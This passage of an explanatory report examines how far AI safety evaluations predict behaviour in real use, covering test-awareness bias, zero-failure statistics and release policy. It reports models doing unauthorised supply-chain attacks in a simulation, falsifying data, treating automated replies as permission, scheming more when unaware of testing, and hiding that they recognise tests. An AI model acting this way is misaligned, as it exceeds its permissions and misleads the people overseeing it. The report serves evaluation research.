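$$P_D = P_T - \text{ED} = 5\% - (-20\%) = 25\%$$

The developer has to withdraw the claim. The claim would have held for any differential of −5 points or above, since −5 gives a rate in use of exactly 10%. If the evidence only placed the differential between −20 and −2 points, the rate in use could be from 7% to 25%, and the developer could neither keep the claim nor say that it was false.

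The −20 is hard to estimate. If evaluators could measure the model's scheming in ordinary contexts, they would see the 25% directly and wouldn't need to subtract anything. The formula is most useful when they can measure the differential on a sample of tasks and have reason to apply it to the rest.

A differential of zero doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction, because it is defined for a fixed set of tasks. If users bring different tasks from those in the test, evaluators also have to adjust for the difference in tasks.

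### An audit that ends in a narrower claim

Vishwarupe and colleagues turn the framework into an audit protocol called TRACE. It ends with a report that sets the original claim beside the version that the evidence supports. An auditor would proceed as follows:

1. Write the claim in measurable form, with the behaviour, the scoring rule, the model version, the intended use and any safety limit.
2. Build test-like and ordinary contexts for the same tasks, and ask people who don't know which is which to tell them apart.
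3. Collect the available evidence that the model treats the contexts differently. This can come from its behaviour, its statements or its internal activations.
4. Run the tasks again in the ordinary contexts, estimate the differential, and remove suspicious cues one at a time to see which ones matter.
5. Assign the claim to a class and restrict it accordingly.

An outside auditor can carry out most of the protocol without access to the model's internals, because it relies mainly on behaviour. The paper doesn't show how well the protocol works in practice. It reanalyses three published cases without new measurements, and none of them included the comparison in step 4. The anti-scheming experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research come closest, and in them suppressing awareness raised covert behaviour. But the published results contained neither a rate for ordinary use nor a usable safety limit,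 so Vishwarupe and colleagues could identify a risk of inversion but couldn't confirm that an inversion had occurred.

They call the claim about Claude Opus 4.6's destructive actions while coding a "candidate" for inversion because the model's activations sometimes suggested that it recognised the test. But they acknowledge that nobody measured whether its behaviour changed, so "undetermined" would fit the evidence better.

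Some tasks have no counterpart in ordinary use. A competition problem, or an invented scenario in which a model discovers a plot to replace it, may exist only as a test. In that case there is no *P*<sub>D</sub> to estimate, so the protocol stops and classes any claim about use as undetermined. More testing of the same kind wouldn't change that, though a failure in such a scenario would still show that the model can fail in that way.

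### What no failures in 300 runs shows

Suppose the model deletes nothing in any of its 300 chances. If its true rate of deletion were *p* and the runs were independent, the chance of *n* clean runs would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 runs this is about 1%. A model that deleted files more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a deletion. Much rarer failures would usually go unnoticed, as the last column shows.

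| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |

The row for 520 matches the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests that Kaur uses as an example. She argues that a benchmark of this size can rule out a failure rate of one in a hundred but is far too small to rule out one in ten thousand, which would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. For the rarest and worst harms, she recommends that developers look for other kinds of evidence instead of enlarging benchmarks.

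The limit also rises if the runs aren't independent. Benchmark makers often write many variants of one prompt, and a model that handles one variant safely will probably handle the others safely too. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of variants in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If the 300 chances came from 30 families of 10 with a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth about 158 independent runs, and the upper limit would be roughly 1.9% instead of 1%.

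Evaluators also have to count the same thing in the numerator and the denominator. Kaur describes a test of Claude 2 in which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful responses for four of the prompts. This gives a rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the published figures don't give the rate per response.

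A single failure can support opposite conclusions about different claims. Suppose the 520 prompts produce one harmful response. That proves the model can respond harmfully, but it also favours a harmful response rate of 0.5% over one of 1%, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average. According to Kaur's abstract, a clean result outweighs a single failure for common harms. But when comparing rates of 1% and 0.5%, both results favour the lower rate, the clean result by a factor of about 14 and the single failure by a factor of about 7.

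### What representative inputs and generalisation add

A large sample puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for the kind of cases it contains. OpenAI's system card for Astra describes a simulated research task that Apollo Research used to test the model. Astra falsified data in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, which gives an upper limit of 0.015%. In a slightly different version of the task, which used the ordinary prompt, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, more than ten times that limit.

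Evaluators can apply the limit to real use only if their inputs represent that use. Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real messages. The benchmarks don't resemble ordinary traffic, as expected for sets of harmful requests. They may still resemble messages from people who are trying to cause harm, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such messages to compare them with.

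Even representative inputs can't include every wording an attacker might try. A model may refuse a harmful request because of a familiar phrase, then comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense. Evaluators can check for this by testing reworded requests and kinds of attack that weren't used in the model's training. If the model refuses those too, that is evidence that its safety generalises beyond the original prompts.

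Kaur therefore asks for a sample large enough to give a limit for the tested cases, representative inputs to extend that limit to similar cases in use, and evidence of generalisation to support claims about cases that nobody has tried. Her sample-size calculations cover only the first requirement, so a benchmark that is large enough by her figures may still provide no evidence about real use.

### When one model looks safer than another

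Comparing two models' harm rates usually takes more data than setting a limit on one model's rate. Kaur calculates that evaluators would need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 0.5% and 1%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%.

A flaw in a test cancels out of a comparison between two models only if it affects both equally. For example, two models could both misbehave in 5% of test cases, but in 7% and 25% of cases in actual use. How two models rank can also depend on the test. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and most published comparisons support this, but one of AISI's does not.

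| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attacks on off-limits targets planted in very hard tasks | 0% | 55.4% |
| OpenAI: serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 34 | 73 |
| Apollo Research: falsified data in a simulated research task | 0.17% | 36% |
| AISI: completed unauthorised attacks in simulated cybersecurity tasks | 29.2% | 6.3% |

The gap between 34 and 73 flags is too large to be plausibly due to chance, so OpenAI can claim that Astra drew fewer serious flags on tasks like those. Test recognition complicates even that claim, because Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol's. When OpenAI removed the tasks where either model had mentioned one, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, but the models may have recognised other tests without writing it down. In Apollo's own tests, Astra often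 stated that it was being evaluated, and Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour there were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

AISI's result can be consistent with the other three. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so a more capable model could complete more attacks even if it were no more inclined to start them. The four tests support separate claims about which model did better in each situation, but not a general claim that either Astra or Sol is safer.

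### The Astra simulation as a restricted claim

AISI's result, which it published on 28 September 2026, is easy to overstate. A headline might say that Astra attacks outside software in 29% of cases. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the main conditions. AISI tested the model before its public release, inside a simulation, with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off. The attacks were *supply-chain attacks*, which target software that other software depends on. A claim that keeps to the evidence could read:

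In AISI's simulated cybersecurity tasks, with cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. These rates are not estimates of how often the models would do this in real use.

This supports the claim that Astra did something unauthorised in the simulation. It is weaker evidence that Astra can carry out such an attack on real systems, because other language models generated all the tools' responses, so an attack counted as complete when the simulated world behaved as if it had worked. Zero Energy ran on actual systems, which makes it better evidence of what Astra can do to a network. The supply-chain simulation is more useful for judging what Astra may try without permission.

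The percentage depends heavily on the instructions. In its 3 September system card, OpenAI gives AISI's earlier count of 60 in 499 samples, or 12%, for a version that didn't say whether the internet was off limits. When AISI ruled out internet use more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500, or 0.4%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 1.4%. The clearer instructions cut the rate about 30-fold but didn't eliminate the behaviour.

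The automatic replies to Astra may also have affected the rate. Astra often asked for permission before it acted, and an automatic message told it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. A real supervisor might have said no, so the rate would probably be lower for a user who answers such questions. It could be closer to AISI's for a user who leaves the agent unattended.

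AISI names Astra's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had worked out that the environment was simulated, 29.2% would be too high an estimate for real use. But models can be wrong about this. In earlier incidents, other companies' models decided that parts of a real environment were simulated and then acted on real targets.

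AISI was running further experiments on this question when OpenAI published the system card. If Astra attacked just as often when it believed its surroundings were real, evaluators could drop the caveat about simulation awareness. They would still have to repeat the test with the classifiers on before making any claim about the public version.

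## How should reports and release decisions treat a test's limits?

If the coding assistant's developer published only "75% on 400 tasks", the second company, where 60% of jobs are messy, might expect about 75% and get 50%. If the developer also published the success rates for tidy and messy tasks (80% and 30%), the company could work out the 50% itself. Publishing such breakdowns lets readers adjust a result to their own conditions, which evaluators can't do for every reader.

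### What a report has to state

| What to state | Example for the coding assistant | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and date | Version 2.1, tested in March | A later version may do better or worse |
| Harness and tools | The developer's own harness, with no internet access | Other software can change the score |
| Budget | One attempt per task, with up to $3 of computing | A larger budget may raise the score |
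| Safeguards | On, as in the product | With safeguards off, the result shows what the model can do, not what customers will get |
| Mix of tasks | 360 tidy and 40 messy, with a success rate for each | Readers can reweight the score for their own jobs |
| Suspect runs | 6 successes with a looked-up fix, counted as failures | Counting them as successes would give 76.5% |
| Known range | Tasks of up to four hours | The score says little about longer tasks |
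| Expiry | A new model version or harness, or publication of the solutions | The old score may no longer hold |

How suspect runs are counted changes this score by only 1.5 points, but METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours depending on how METR counted cheating.

The expiry entry should name an event that would invalidate the score, because a date alone is a poor guide. A score can become useless within a week if someone posts the solutions online, while a year-old score may still hold if the model, the harness and the users' tasks have stayed the same.

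Some details, such as the exact questions in a test of biological weapons knowledge, are too dangerous to publish, but developers can give them to a few trusted organisations. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers already share many details of their evaluations with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes.

### How much developers disclose

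In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this information is public. They reviewed 52 papers to decide what should accompany a test result, interviewed 12 people who produce or use such results, and built an online tool that gathers published results into standard records. The tool covers about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

The results covered 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of these lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, from 93.9%. For tests of agents, the entries for the evaluation plan and its limits were always missing.

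Such settings can greatly affect scores. In the CleanScore audit, the limit on answer length was one reason one model's score fell by 22 points.

Developers disclosed less than outside evaluators. Across 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both had published results, the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while the developers' records contained none.

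These figures may overstate how much developers leave undisclosed. The tool draws on test logs, leaderboards and contributed records, so a setting that a developer mentions only in a long system card could appear as missing. The closest thing the cards have to an expiry date is a field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained. Nobody has filled it in for any benchmark, but the field is new and voluntary, so this isn't evidence that developers refuse to give the information.

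Readers can rarely check a score against a second source, because 98.2% of the pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences will be due to chance, since the threshold does not account for sampling noise.

Complete settings would let someone repeat a test but wouldn't make it representative of real use.

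### The operational design domain

Makers of automated vehicles already declare the conditions in which they intend a vehicle to drive itself, including the area, the types of road, the weather and the traffic. This set of conditions is called the vehicle's *operational design domain*. For example, a robotaxi company might declare a few districts of one city in dry weather.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the domain is part of a safety claim, not a qualification to add later. Suppose two companies run identical cars that crash once per million miles in dry weather and five times per million miles in rain. If the first company drives 10% of its miles in rain, it averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 crashes per million miles. If the second drives 40% of its miles in rain, it averages 2.6. The claim "these cars crash 1.4 times per million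 miles" is therefore true only for the first company, and it is incomplete unless it specifies the driving conditions.

Public data often lack this information. California had companies report how far they drove their test vehicles and how often the automated system disengaged. But the companies chose different routes and conditions, and the state says the reports are not a direct comparison of their safety. National crash reports don't include miles driven, so a company with more cars on the road will tend to have more crashes in the data.

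A study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars compared their crash rates with those of human drivers, but its conclusions apply only to the conditions it matched. It also relied on Waymo's own mileage data. OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour have the same weakness, because in both cases the company with the best data also has an interest in the result.

The comparison with general-purpose models breaks down in several ways:

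- **Enforcement.** A robotaxi company can keep its cars out of the snow. People can ask a general-purpose model for almost anything, and the classifiers that block some requests make mistakes.
- **Exposure.** Miles are a natural unit for driving. For a language model, a failure rate per message, per task and per hour can give quite different impressions.
- **Adversaries.** Rain doesn't look for a car's weaknesses, but attackers look for requests that defeat a model's safeguards.
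- **Test recognition.** A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so even a test inside the declared domain may mislead.

Limiting use to tested conditions works better for a product than for the model inside it. A company that sells an assistant for drafting hospital letters can state which types of letter, languages and hospitals it has tested, and can block other uses.

### How a review graded the evidence on loss of control

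In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of loss of control, which they define as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer an AI system's behaviour. Researchers can hardly test this risk in its real domain. The studies examined eight properties that could contribute to it, such as strategic deception and *autonomous replication*, a system's ability to create and maintain copies of itself. Some studies covered more than one property, which gave 25 cases to grade.

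Three of the researchers rated each case on construct validity, on how much of the property the study covered, and on external validity. The possible grades were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority decided. For external validity, they considered:

- whether the models and tasks were representative
- how realistic the setting was
- whether the prompts and the number of attempts were suitable for bringing out the behaviour
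- how far the experimenters' choices could have shaped the result
- whether the model might have recognised the test

No case received "reasonable" for external validity. The researchers graded 24 of the 25 "proceed with caution" and one "insufficient".

They then combined the three grades with the direction of each study's findings to label each property. Six properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation, were "weakly plausible". Autonomous replication was "speculative" because the two studies of it disagreed. Situational awareness, a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, was "weakly implausible". These labels describe the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability, so "weakly plausible" doesn't mean unlikely.

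The labels depend on the scoring rules. Stricter raters could have reduced five of the six weakly plausible properties to speculative, leaving only strategic deception as weakly plausible. A study could also earn the strongest label with only "caution" for external validity if its grades on the other two measures were good. This happened once, for a study that found little situational awareness. Because 24 of 25 cases received the same grade, the scale can't show which studies come closest to real use.

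The review covers models available up to mid-2025. Its conclusion about situational awareness already looks dated in one respect, because newer models in *EvalDetectBench*, published in 2026, were good at telling tests from real use when asked. But situational awareness also includes a model's knowledge of itself, which that benchmark doesn't measure.

Uuk and colleagues suggest that high external validity may be unachievable for the most dangerous properties, because responsible researchers can't create the real conditions. For example, they can't let a model copy itself onto strangers' computers. Accidents provide some evidence from real conditions, such as the 10 runs in which agents in an AISI test acted against real targets. The review recommends incident reporting, but warns that people might not detect the worst failures or be able to recover from them.

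Regulators can avoid two mistakes by matching the standard of evidence to the decision. Demanding the same quality of evidence for every risk could lead them to neglect loss of control just because it is hard to study safely, while accepting weaker evidence for every purpose could lead them to act on claims that nobody has properly tested. Evidence that must be interpreted cautiously can justify funding better tests and monitoring, as Uuk and colleagues recommend, but it can't show how often models deceive people in ordinary use.

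### Decisions when the measurement fails

Developers sometimes have to decide before better evidence exists. O'Brien notes in *Evaluation Awareness* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie release and safeguard decisions to risk thresholds, and use evaluations to judge whether a model has crossed them. If a test can't show which side of a threshold a model is on, the developer needs a default.

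In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It strengthened its controls and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet them. On 1 September it classed the model as Critical, and two days later it began a limited release. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities.

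METR didn't trust any of its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores instead. From these, it concluded that Sol had not reached the Critical level for AI self-improvement.

OpenAI therefore assumed that Astra might be above a threshold until it had evidence otherwise, while METR accepted indirect evidence that Sol was below one. Their situations differed. METR had other evidence suggesting that Sol was below the threshold, although OpenAI had supplied some of it. METR was also estimating a capability, while OpenAI had to choose controls. A developer could think METR's conclusion was probably right and still add safeguards in case it was wrong.

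### The case for precaution and its costs

Suppose safeguards cost *C* and would prevent harm worth *H* if the model has a dangerous ability. If *p* is the probability that it does, the safeguards are worth their cost when

$$p > \frac{C}{H}$$

If safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent $2 billion of harm, they are worth adding when the probability of that harm is above 1%. A poor test may leave a wide range of plausible probabilities, some above 1% and some below.

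| Plausible range for *p* | Largest expected loss from adding safeguards | Largest expected loss from omitting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 30% | $10 million | $580 million |
| 0.01% to 1.2% | $19.8 million | $4 million |

In the first row, adding safeguards is the cautious choice, since the developer would lose at most $10 million by adding them and could lose $580 million by leaving them out. In the second row, the developer still can't rule out a probability above 1%, but adding safeguards risks the larger loss. Being unable to rule out a harm is therefore not enough to justify a restriction. The decision also depends on the size of the possible harm, the cost of the restriction and at least a rough range for the probability. Money is a poor measure of some harms, and people may reasonably give irreversible ones extra weight.

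Precaution also gives developers a reason to improve their tests, because a model stays restricted until good evidence shows that it lacks a dangerous ability. If restrictions began only after someone proved that the model had the ability, its developer would benefit from not looking for it.

Restricting a model can also harm people other than its developer. For example, restricting its cyber abilities keeps security staff from using them to find and fix weaknesses. A cautious developer may also lose customers to a less cautious one, in which case the restriction may prevent little harm. Uuk and colleagues add that regulators who overestimate the risk of loss of control could neglect more immediate and measurable harms, while those who underestimate it could fall behind the technology.

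Developers can limit these drawbacks by restricting only the risky ability, as OpenAI did with Astra's public version, and by stating in advance what evidence would lead them to lift the restriction. Without such a statement, a temporary restriction could last indefinitely, because a convincing test may become harder to run. O'Brien cites AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. He therefore recommends stronger safeguards after release. He also cites a NIST report that found broad agreement on the need for monitoring but few validated methods.

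### Legal duties and voluntary guidance

The EU's AI Act makes part of this law. Article 55(1) requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice turns these duties into detailed steps, as explained by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code is voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign it must still obey the Act but can show compliance in another way.

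The Code requires signatories to use testing methods that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The methods must also match both what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also covers when assessments expire. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market and repeat it under specified conditions. In between, they run lighter evaluations at chosen trigger points, such as a change in user access or in the computing power available to the model. An introductory principle supports precaution when the data don't yet allow a complete assessment. Under another, signatories should consider the software around a model, even though the chapter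 applies to models, not finished products.

The Act has separate duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but the EU has postponed their start date. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, note that Article 10 covers assumptions about what a system's data measure. They propose going further with a "Validity Case", which the law does not require. In it, an institution would state the claim it relies on, the evidence for that claim and the uses the evidence permits. For example, a clinic with a system that accurately detects diabetic eye disease in photographs would need more evidence before using it to guide treatment. If the evidence failed, the institution would have to narrow the use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider decisions based on it.

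NIST's guidance is voluntary. In January 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, the draft advises evaluators to qualify their claims and not to generalise beyond what a benchmark was meant to cover. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reported a gap between benchmark performance and results after deployment. A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), helps organisations design their own assessments of an AI system's real-world effects.

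NIST has also started running its own tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that process both images and text. This should reduce direct contamination, but the questions can still differ from real use.

International guidance is advisory too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a panel of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, warns that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. The best-practice document from NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes, leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope.

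Guidance on when a test result becomes outdated is uneven. The EU Code sets trigger points for new evaluations, but a public submission, The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), criticises NIST's draft for not explaining when evaluators should test a model again.
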